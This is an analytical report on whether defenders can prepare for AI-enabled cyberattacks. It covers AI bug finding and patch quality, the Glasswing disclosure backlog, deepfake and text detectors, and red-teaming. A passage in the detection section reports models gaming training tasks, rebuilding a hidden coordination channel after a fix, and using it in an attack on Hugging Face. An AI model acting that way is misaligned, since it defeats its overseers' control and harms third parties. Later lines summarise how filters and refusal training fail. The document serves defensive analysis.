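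DARPA's average cost of $152 per task is the cost per successful submission of any kind, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A submission could be a patch, a demonstration, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle linking several of these, so the figure is not the cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, although the money also paid for finding real, unplanted flaws.

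When Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing, an older technique, alone on the final's programs, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models, which could produce correctly formatted files and work out what conditions an input had to meet. But the differences in the teams' scores depended mostly on whether their systems kept running. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have caused two of the leading systems to fail. The researchers estimate that a team that had reliably applied standard techniques could have finished in the top three. Defenders can do that kind of engineering before a better model arrives.

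The contest produced a defense that was in use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. By March, the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to sign up. Theori, which came third, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted the help but could not get permission.

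### How often AI-written patches are wrong

Automated patching scores rose sharply on the benchmark SEC-bench during 2026, but they may overstate how much patching improved. SEC-bench tests agents on known flaws in C and C++ programs, and the best score listed in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* in February was 22.3 percent. By September, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, had measured a SEC-bench score of 97.3 percent for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. They did not trust the result, because the benchmark accepts a patch if one known input no longer crashes the program. The agents may also have been remembering existing fixes, since on average a quarter of the patches from the agents they studied closely resembled the ones human developers had published years before.

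PatchBench, their stricter test, has 213 tasks in which the correct fix lies away from the place where the program crashes. The researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code so that a memorized patch would not fit. They also tested the patches on other inputs that should no longer cause a crash and on harmless inputs that should still work. Codex stopped the original crash in 97.2 percent of tasks but solved only 59.2 percent. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks, and giving Codex five times the budget raised its score only to 61.5 percent. These tasks are unusually hard, so agents probably do better on the average flaw.

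The contest final provides error rates for more ordinary flaws, though with older models. Zhang and colleagues had two experts review patches that had passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 20 of the 53 patches written by Anthropic's Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of the 57 written by a simpler agent (46 percent). The more accurate finalists, which had added further checks such as fuzzing the program again after patching it, got 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong.

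The most common mistake agents made in PatchBench was to add a check at the point where the program crashes but leave the original error in place, so a different input can still reach it. A maintainer who accepts such a patch may believe the flaw is gone and stop looking. Other patches break the software. In one task, an agent stopped a crash by deleting the whole section of code that collected information about encrypted connections.

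Human review remains slow. In April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because Anthropic had professionals check the most severe reports before sending them. More reviewers and better tests would have helped, and neither requires a frontier model. But repair tools built around a particular model can become outdated as newer models arrive. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the second- and third-placed systems from DARPA's contest solved 42.7 and 29.6 percent of PatchBench, well behind Codex with the same model. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the systems' frameworks, which sometimes stopped early or failed to retrieve the relevant code.

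### How many of the attackers' flaws will defenders fix?

A long list of patched flaws protects people only if it includes the flaws that attackers would have used. The protection that patching gives can be written as a product of three shares:

*protection = share of attackers' future finds that defenders also find × share of those correctly fixed × share of machines with the fix installed*

The first share is the overlap, and the second and third refer only to flaws inside it. All three have to be in place before the attackers strike. The table uses illustrative values. A correct-fix rate of 80 percent is about what the better contest finalists achieved, and 59 percent is Codex's score on the harder PatchBench tasks.

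| Overlap | Correctly fixed | Installed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| 60% | 80% | 70% | 34% |
| 60% | 59% | 70% | 25% |
| 60% | 80% | 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Protection cannot exceed the smallest of the three shares. Even a very good AI finder does little for a hospital that rarely installs updates, and installing updates quickly doesn't help much if defenders find different flaws from the ones attackers find.

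Before AI, the overlap seems to have been low. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a dataset of more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and found that 15 to 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. Both estimates measure rediscovery by people, so they are only a rough guide to the overlap when both sides use AI.

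Shared tools could raise the overlap considerably. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, of which defenders find 200 and attackers will find 50. If both sides search at random, defenders can expect to have found 10 of the attackers' 50, an overlap of 20 percent. If both use models that find the same flaws first, the defenders' 200 could include all 50. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's search. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file, partly because the copies might otherwise have found the same bug hundreds of times.

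But attackers can also steer their searches toward files that defenders rank as unimportant, or spend far more on one target than its maintainers could. A newer model available only to attackers would also find flaws outside the defenders' list. Shared AI tools probably increase the overlap between what attackers and defenders find when current models can find the flaws easily, and increase it much less for other flaws.

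The average also doesn't account for how many chances an attacker gets. Suppose an attacker could get in through any one of ten flaws, and each has a 90 percent chance of having been patched. At least one will still be open about 65 percent of the time. Defenders do better when an attack needs several flaws at once, like the browser exploit for which Mythos Preview combined four. With 51 percent protection against each flaw, all four would be open only about 6 percent of the time. Both calculations assume that the flaws are independent, but in practice a company that misses one update has often missed others.

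### When a patch shows attackers the flaw

A published patch can help attackers, because comparing the code before and after shows where the flaw was. Machines without the patch then become easier to attack. Security researchers call a flaw at this stage an N-day. Carlini and colleagues consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, since attackers already know that the flaw exists and only have to write the exploit.

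Writing an exploit for a known flaw has become cheap. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws from 2024 and 2025 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half succeeded. Starting from an automated bug report, the model produced one of the exploits in half a day for under $1,000. This was a laboratory test on flaws that developers had patched more than a year earlier, so it shows how quickly a capable attacker could act, but not how quickly criminals act in practice. Still, maintainers have far less room for delay than they used to. Software vendors took an average of 52 days to produce a fix in 2021, according to Google Project Zero figures cited by Shen and colleagues, and the hospitals in Guo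 and colleagues' review needed 471 days to deploy one.

Anthropic's 45-day wait before publishing technical details helps less if a model can work out those details from the patch. For open-source software, anyone can read the changed code the day the patch comes out.

Patching early can therefore leave more machines exposed for a while. Suppose 1,000 machines share an exploitable flaw, and attackers have a 20 percent chance of finding it on their own within a year. Without a patch, the expected number of machines open to attack by the end of that year is 200. Suppose instead that maintainers publish a patch, attackers turn it into an exploit the next day, and 70 percent of machines have installed it after a month. The other 300 are open to attack. Under these assumptions, the patch lowers expected exposure only once the share of unpatched machines falls below the attackers' chance of finding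 the flaw on their own. When 95 percent of machines have installed it, 50 remain exposed, and the patch is clearly worthwhile.

As vulnerability-finding AI spreads, attackers become more likely to find the flaw themselves, which strengthens the case for publishing a patch. If their chance of finding it reached 80 percent, publishing would be better than staying silent as soon as a fifth of the machines had installed the patch. Maintainers can also get more machines patched before the fix's code becomes public. Lightwell delivers fixes to its customers through private channels, and participants in its priority-repair program can keep a flaw confidential for a time. Other users of the same libraries have to wait for the public release, when attackers can see the fix too.

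## What happened when defenders received vulnerability-finding AI first?

Project Glasswing tests how much defenders can do with a head start. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026 with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before similar models reached attackers. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organizations would join.

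Open-weight models would match Mythos Preview by November if they lagged by the usual amount of time, so Anthropic's figures for November 2 show roughly what defenders had achieved by the end of their head start.

### Where the findings piled up

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source projects itself. It brought in six outside security firms to triage the findings, checking whether each suspected flaw is real and how serious it is. The firms then report each flaw they confirm to the project's maintainers. The table gives the November 2 totals from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) and the share of findings that had not passed each step.

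| Step | Findings | Share that passed | Share that had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 | – | – |
| Outside firms checked it | 6,376 | 16.8% of suspected flaws | 83.2% |
| The firms judged it valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of checked findings | 5.8% |
| Maintainers received a report after a check | 1,862 | 31.0% of valid findings | 69.0% |
| Maintainers received a report without a check | 3,225 | 8.5% of suspected flaws | – |
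| Maintainers received a report of either kind | 5,087 | 13.4% of suspected flaws | 86.6% |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 | 12.4% of reports | 87.6% |

Most of the 5,087 reports bypassed the outside firms, often because maintainers had asked for everything the models found. The reports are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 valid findings. They went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each.

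Most suspected flaws had not got past the first check, and Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. The firms often did not report even confirmed flaws, leaving 4,147 valid findings unreported. Other people had already reported some of these, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers had released about 1.7 patches for every 100 suspected flaws.

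By May, Anthropic had counted 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. That share is only roughly comparable with the November one, which covers flaws of every severity. Anthropic expected many more patches because most maintainers were still early in their 90-day window. Maintainers did patch more flaws, but the number of suspected flaws also grew, from 23,019 to 37,966.

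### The dispute over the numbers

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, thinks the results look like a "staggering failure". In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he put the number of fixed flaws at 217, about a third of Anthropic's figure. He could credit Anthropic with 442 CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. That is about 0.5 percent of the CVEs published in 2026, and VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442.

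The figure of 217 is Garrity's count of the entries that Anthropic had marked "fixed" in its public ledger of findings. Anthropic first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint for each finding and adds the details later, so outsiders can check that the details have not changed. The dashboard's 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, treats the 217 as part of the 629.

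Other ledger figures support that reading. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger had another 4,866 findings that maintainers had received but Anthropic had not marked as fixed. Adding the 217 gives 5,083 reports, almost exactly the dashboard's total. So about 410 flaws apparently had a patch but no "fixed" label. Anthropic keeps the names of affected projects secret until the disclosure period ends, and it may also wait until then to change the label.

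Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled depends on the ledger, where he found only 15 more fixed entries in November than in September. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he had noted that the dashboard showed 421 patches in September, so by that measure maintainers added 208 in about two months. He also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, although maintainers could not have fixed flaws that nobody had reported to them.

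He has a better case on the quality of the findings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Maintainers who trusted Claude's ratings would have put many less serious flaws at the top of their list.

The ledger also has more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Duplicates as Anthropic defines them may be worse for maintainers, because one company reported the same bug to them more than once. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. The November dashboard has 3,225, after Anthropic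 removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so about a third of those reports probably wasted maintainers' time. Waiting also had a downside, since Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

The 94.2 percent rate is the share of checked findings that the outside firms considered real, and they had checked only 17 percent of the total. They gave priority to findings that looked serious, so the rate for the rest may be higher or lower. The rate also counts bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slower one.

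It is hard to draw any conclusion from the two exploited CVEs. One, in the publishing software Ghost, let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Garrity suggests that the other flaws may not be of much use to attackers. But the number of exploited flaws would also be low if maintainers had patched the dangerous ones before attackers found them.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells the models that find the flaws, and VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. Garrity's September post ends with an advertisement for that data.

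### Owners who fix their own code

The dashboard covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out what Anthropic's partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic said that by May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it said that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches.

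Two other results show how fast organizations can fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and can suggest fixes, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks, or about 700 a week. Maintainers would have averaged only about 21 a week even if they had released all 629 patches on the dashboard after Glasswing began.

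These figures all come from Anthropic, which did not say how serious the Claude Security flaws were. Still, its explanation for the difference is plausible. A company that scans its own code can give the results directly to a paid developer, while an open-source fix usually has to wait until an outsider reports the flaw and a volunteer has time to work on it. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays people to work on it. The Claude Security customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so they did not need early access to Mythos Preview.

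Volunteers can also fix flaws quickly if they receive a few well-checked reports. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws and says it has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80 percent of them. It checks every finding and includes evidence that maintainers can reproduce. The sample is small and self-reported, and a service that checks every finding this way could not get through 38,000 suspected flaws quickly.

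Large companies have backlogs of their own. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery in which three in four security teams said their backlog had grown over the past year. Most large companies had more than a thousand unassessed findings, and about a quarter had more than ten thousand. Nearly half of the teams at organizations with at least 5,000 employees closed findings or moved them down the list without fully checking them. Among teams that did this, 57 percent said at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real, so they were probably setting aside many real flaws.

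### The maintainers' side

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. In January 2026 he stopped paying for bug reports because so many were worthless AI-generated text, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The reports have since become much better, but there are still too many. He wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), his slides for a talk in October, that each report takes hours to days to assess and that better reports take longer. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick.

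By November Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of 34 he discussed publicly, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet assessed nine. He had therefore rejected about three-quarters of those he had assessed. This does not directly contradict the 94.2 percent, because VulnCheck links the reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, which sends out findings that no human has checked. Stenberg also used a stricter standard than the outside firms, which count a real bug as valid, because he has to decide whether an attacker could gain anything from it. He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

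Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts. The maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can read them before a fix exists.

OpenSSL's maintainers have a similar problem. They described in Infosecurity Magazine how the reports and enquiries sent to their security address rose from about nine a month in 2025 to as many as 70. They received just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months and published 43 CVEs from them, about one for every ten reports. Ruling out a vulnerability can take longer than confirming one, because it is often harder to prove that attackers cannot exploit something than that they can.

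Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The duplicates are encouraging because they suggest that defenders may find the same flaws as attackers, but maintainers have to read every report and match up the copies. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches.

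Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, no longer thinks outside reports deserve special treatment. He argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) that maintainers can now run the same models themselves, so they learn little from an outsider's report that they could not find on their own. They lack a way to tell which findings are real, and he doubts that outsiders can help with this unless the maintainers already trust them. If he is right, giving the projects more people of their own would help more than hiring more security firms.

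### Attempts to speed up repair

In October, Anthropic launched the OSS Scanner so that maintainers could get findings without waiting for it to clear its review backlog. The free service scans open-source projects and sends the results to their maintainers without human review. Anthropic had by then checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 suspected flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Each report includes an explanation of the bug, how to reproduce it and, where possible, a proposed fix. Because the findings may be wrong, Anthropic sets no deadline for making them public unless a human later confirms them.

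In an early test of Anthropic's OSS Scanner, outside experts reviewed 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 good enough to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). By the launch, maintainers had submitted 116 requests to enroll. But the service only shortens the wait before a report is sent, and maintainers still have to check each report. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws, so the projects with the fewest people are the least able to use it.

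In a pilot, GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, and its parent company Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe the pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

Several industry coalitions offer to do part of the repair work. IBM and Red Hat say they have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind Lightwell, their patching service. The software company Chainguard created the Athena coalition after two banks told it they were finding more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix. Members pool the flaws they find, and Chainguard patches them privately and gives members the repaired versions before anyone discloses the flaws. Members also add temporary protections where no clean patch exists. The Linux Foundation's coalition, Akrites, plans to set up a standard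 process for disclosing flaws in open-source packages and a shared team to respond to them.

The results so far are hard to judge. Chainguard's chief executive said in July that Athena had "processed" more than 40,000 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but outsiders cannot tell from this how many it had fixed. Lightwell's 400-odd fixes to Java libraries are more concrete.

The US government launched its own program, Gold Eagle, on July 14. The Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it as a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and companies take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. In August, CISA introduced a tool that checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before they reach the system it uses to coordinate disclosure (ExecutiveGov, *CISA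 Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). The tool could help with the problem Torvalds complained about, at least for flaws that researchers report to CISA.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to fix first. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that coordination does not supply the engineers needed to install fixes, and that federal agencies are already missing mandatory deadlines for fixing flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix.

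### What could have been ready before April 2026

Hiring and training people for triage could have started before Mythos Preview existed. If each of the 31,590 suspected flaws that the outside firms had not checked takes one working day, which is within Stenberg's range, checking them all would take about 144 person-years at 220 working days a year. At $200,000 per person per year, that would cost about $29 million, less than a third of the credits Anthropic set aside for using the model. The difficulty is finding 144 people who know the code. If Valsorda is right that they also need the maintainers' trust, a project should recruit them years before the reports arrive.

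Funding for maintainers could also have come much earlier. Eleven of the 23 projects on a list of critical open-source software had only one or two maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. OpenSSL's maintainers recall that companies invested more in such projects after Heartbleed, a severe flaw discovered in OpenSSL in 2014, but they worry that the lesson is being forgotten. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which has supported the OpenSSL Foundation, is one model for steadier funding. Most of Anthropic's support for Glasswing came as credits for its own models, which maintainers can use to search for flaws and draft patches but which don't pay them for their time.

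Companies that use open-source software could have prepared by listing the components in their products. Without such a list, a company may not know that it uses a newly patched library, or which products it needs to update. Making the list requires no AI, and it is useful whichever component turns out to have the flaw.

Faster updating may be the most valuable preparation, because a patch protects only the machines that have it. Federal News Network's *Gold Eagle won't stop breaches on its own* (2026) cites a finding by the telecommunications company Verizon that the median time from a flaw's disclosure to its patching was 43 days. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of seven days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. The two measures cover different sets of flaws, but they suggest that many organizations were patching too slowly well before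 Glasswing began, when they could already have scheduled more frequent updates. Faster patching would still have addressed only part of the problem, since Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability.

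## Do detectors and red teams need the attacker's capability?

Even perfect patching would not stop an attack that uses no software flaw, such as a phone call in a cloned voice. Defenders try to catch such attacks with detectors. Some look for signs that AI produced a message, image or recording, while others look for the effects of an attack. Defenders also use red teams, which are people or systems that attack a defense to test whether it works.

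### Why detectors miss new generators

A detector of AI output is usually an AI model itself. Its makers collect real images, recordings or texts and AI-generated ones, and train the model to tell them apart. The model learns small statistical differences, such as faint patterns in neighboring pixels or words that a language model overuses. It then gives each new item a score, and its makers choose a cutoff above which an item counts as fake. A lower cutoff catches more fakes but causes more false alarms.

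This training doesn't force the model to learn differences that all generators share. *TwinShift* (2025), a test of voice detectors, warns that detectors often memorize cues from particular generators, and that these cues disappear when a new method arrives. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from Google's generator Nano Banana scored 97.6 percent on that generator's figures but 28.4 percent on figures from OpenAI's generator.

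*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on media that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or through the free checking service TrueMedia.org. The collection had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The study scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher suspicion score than a random real item, so guessing scores 50 percent.

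Open-source detectors had scored close to 100 percent on older academic tests. The researchers report that average AUC on the new collection was 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images, which left many detectors little better than guessing. (The scores they list for three video detectors show a drop of about 41 percent.) The best commercial detectors were right 78 percent of the time on video, 89 percent on audio and 82 percent on images. None reached 90 percent, the researchers' low estimate for trained human analysts.

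New generators explain only part of the loss of accuracy. People tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, and background music confused the audio detectors. But two video detectors were 21.3 percent less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator. Training the detectors on examples from the collection reduced the gap to 5.4 percent.

### How much a few samples help

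Later tests compare the same kind of detector with and without samples from the new generators. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, used videos of people talking to webcams, then a second set made with tools they describe as six months newer. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, collected images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. The best of the 15 existing detectors they tried was right 55.4 percent of the time. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 language models rewrite scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT.

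| Test | Fakes caught without samples | Fakes caught with samples | False alarms with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam videos (Richings and colleagues) | 64.2% | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Images, using the detector AIDE (Ding and colleagues) | 0.1% | 88.2% | 13.9% |
| Abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 26.6% | 99.9% (median for all 23 models) | 1% |

Detector makers need only a new generator's output, not the generator itself, to keep a detector current. Ding and colleagues trained on about 240 fake images per generator, so a developer could easily give detector makers enough samples before a release. That would not help against a generator that criminals had built or altered themselves. Samples also help less than the table suggests when the images come from other collections. The best detector in the study scored 88.5 percent on the researchers' own collection but only about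 70 and 68 percent on two others.

It is hard to predict when a detector will need new samples, even if it has worked on every model so far. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) estimated that a detector nobody updates keeps only 54 percent of its advantage over guessing with each step forward in time, which leaves 16 percent after three steps. Nakajima and Mizuno found a less regular pattern. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models still caught more than 85 percent of the rewrites from 18 of 20 newer models. But they caught only 26.6 percent of those from GPT-5 and 3.8 percent of those from Meta's Muse Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

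Combining detectors did not solve this. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each language model. Together, the detectors caught nearly every rewrite but wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged under 1 percent of those abstracts but missed a third of Muse Glimmer's rewrites.

Video detectors perform particularly badly. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven of them on clips from nine generators showing wars, disasters and other crises. The detectors' average AUCs ranged from 43.9 to 57.3 percent. Detectors built on language models that can process video caught 46 percent of the fakes, but only 1.4 percent after the researchers simulated the effects of sharing the clips on social media. For voices, *Vulnerabilities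 of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) notes that new kinds of generator appear monthly, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

### Detectors that cope better with new generators

Some developers report much better results. *EA-Swin* (2026) describes a video detector that was right 97.4 percent of the time on videos from generators absent from its training. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports an average AUC of 93.4 percent on images from 14 generators released after December 2024. Both sets of developers tested their own method, and detectors often do worse on other people's data.

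Detector makers can also prepare before a new generator exists. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) alter an existing generator to produce realistic images that are hard for their detector to classify, then train the detector on those images. They report that this helps it classify images from generators it wasn't trained on. It probably helps less when a new generator works very differently from the one they altered.

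For text, the best alternative may be to ask a leading general-purpose model. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time with a simple prompt. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully AI-written texts, as many as the commercial detector Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. On stories newer than the models' training data, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percent. The models did worse when AI had only written up or edited a person's ideas, as in Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate, recognized about 81 percent of such texts as AI prose.

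This kind of detection needs no samples from the attacker's model, but it does need a strong model. Desai and colleagues found that detection closely tracked general ability across 61 models, and that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 83 to 94 percent. That favors defenders as long as they can use closed models while most attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones.

### Looking for the effects of an attack

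A bank can stop a fraudulent transfer without knowing whether the caller's voice was real. It only has to notice that a customer who normally pays small bills is sending her savings to an account opened last week, which looks just as unusual however convincing the voice was. Companies monitor their networks in a similar way, watching for signs such as logins at strange hours or large amounts of data leaving the network. They need a record of normal activity and a list of the systems worth protecting, and they can prepare both before a new AI model exists.

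Defenders can detect misbehavior without foreseeing its method and still fail to stop it, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the American think tank CSIS, cites a timeline of the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's models had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on their training tasks, and OpenAI found out because this caused an outage. It fixed only the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

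After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days, according to CSIS. The reconstruction depended on the logs, which can be kept without AI.

Attackers can avoid this kind of detection by staying within normal behavior. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that log monitoring works best against well-known attacks, while AI agents can act like ordinary logged-in users and change methods when they meet resistance. An alert may also come after the attacker has taken the data. Some harms, such as the panic from a fake video of a disaster, have no early effects that a defender can monitor.

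False alarms are a problem even for accurate systems, because attacks are rare. Suppose a company checks 100,000 logins a day, 10 of them by attackers. Its system catches 90 percent of the attackers' logins and wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones. That produces 9 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is real. At ten minutes per alert, the company needs 21 people working eight hours a day to check them all. For half the alerts to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about 1 ordinary login in 11,000.

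The company can reduce false alarms by requiring two warning signs. If a second check, for unusual downloads, has the same error rates and is independent of the first, about 8 attacks and 10 ordinary logins a day will trigger both. In practice the signs are related, since an employee on a business trip may log in from a new place and download more files than usual. Decoy accounts avoid most false alarms because no employee has a reason to log in to one.

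### What red teams can test early

People can stand in for an AI capability that does not exist yet. A company worried about voice cloning can hire an actor to phone its finance department as the chief executive and ask for a payment. Chandra and colleagues considered it impossible to tell the most skilled impersonators from AI by ear, and gave the comedian Jordan Peele's impression of Barack Obama as an example. If the staff send the money, the company knows that its payment rules don't work and can fix them before good voice clones are available.

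Expert hackers can stand in for a future AI attacker. If they break into a company's network, an equally skilled AI could too. The company learns less if they fail, because the AI may be more skilled or more persistent.

Managers can also hold a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through an imagined attack and decide what they would do at each point. This needs no special technology. A hospital might learn from such an exercise that nobody on the night shift has the authority to disconnect its network.

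The most useful early test may be one that assumes a layer of defense has already failed. For example, a company can give its red team an employee's password and see how far the team gets. The result doesn't depend on how a real attacker would obtain the password, so it remains useful even if later attackers get in by a method nobody has thought of.

Human testers cannot reproduce the scale of an AI attack. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 gets through a company's defenses. A human red team that makes 20 attempts has a 2 percent chance of getting in at least once, whereas AI agents that make 5,000 attempts have a 99 percent chance. Speed is easier to imitate. A company can replay the alerts from an old attack at ten times the original pace to see when its staff fall behind, but the recording will not change in response to what the staff do.

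Tests with weaker AI models can be misleading too. A company that had tested a network like AISI's Zero Energy only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no warning that GPT-6 Astra could take it over. Red-teaming is therefore a mixed defense, since much of it can start early but testers have to repeat it when a much stronger model arrives. Even then they will miss some problems, because a safe test cannot, as CSIS notes, perfectly reproduce a real crisis or a classified network.

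### Should defenders train AI attackers?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) recommends that defenders go beyond testing with existing models and train agents specifically to attack. It argues that AI agents can profit from obscure targets without being expert hackers because failed attempts cost little. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 1,000 succeeds, each success costs the attacker $2,000 on average, which may be much less than the attacker gains. Some people doubt that criminals will rely on such unreliable tools, but the paper replies that phishing kits were also unreliable at first and still made money.

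The next premise is that restrictions on AI models will not prevent these attacks:

- Removing hacking material from the training data does not remove the general reasoning that a model needs to work out new attacks.
- Training a model to refuse does not stop attackers who have its weights.
- Filters that check single requests or answers can miss a harmful task made up of harmless-looking steps.
- Limits on who may use a model fail once it leaks or someone else builds an equivalent.

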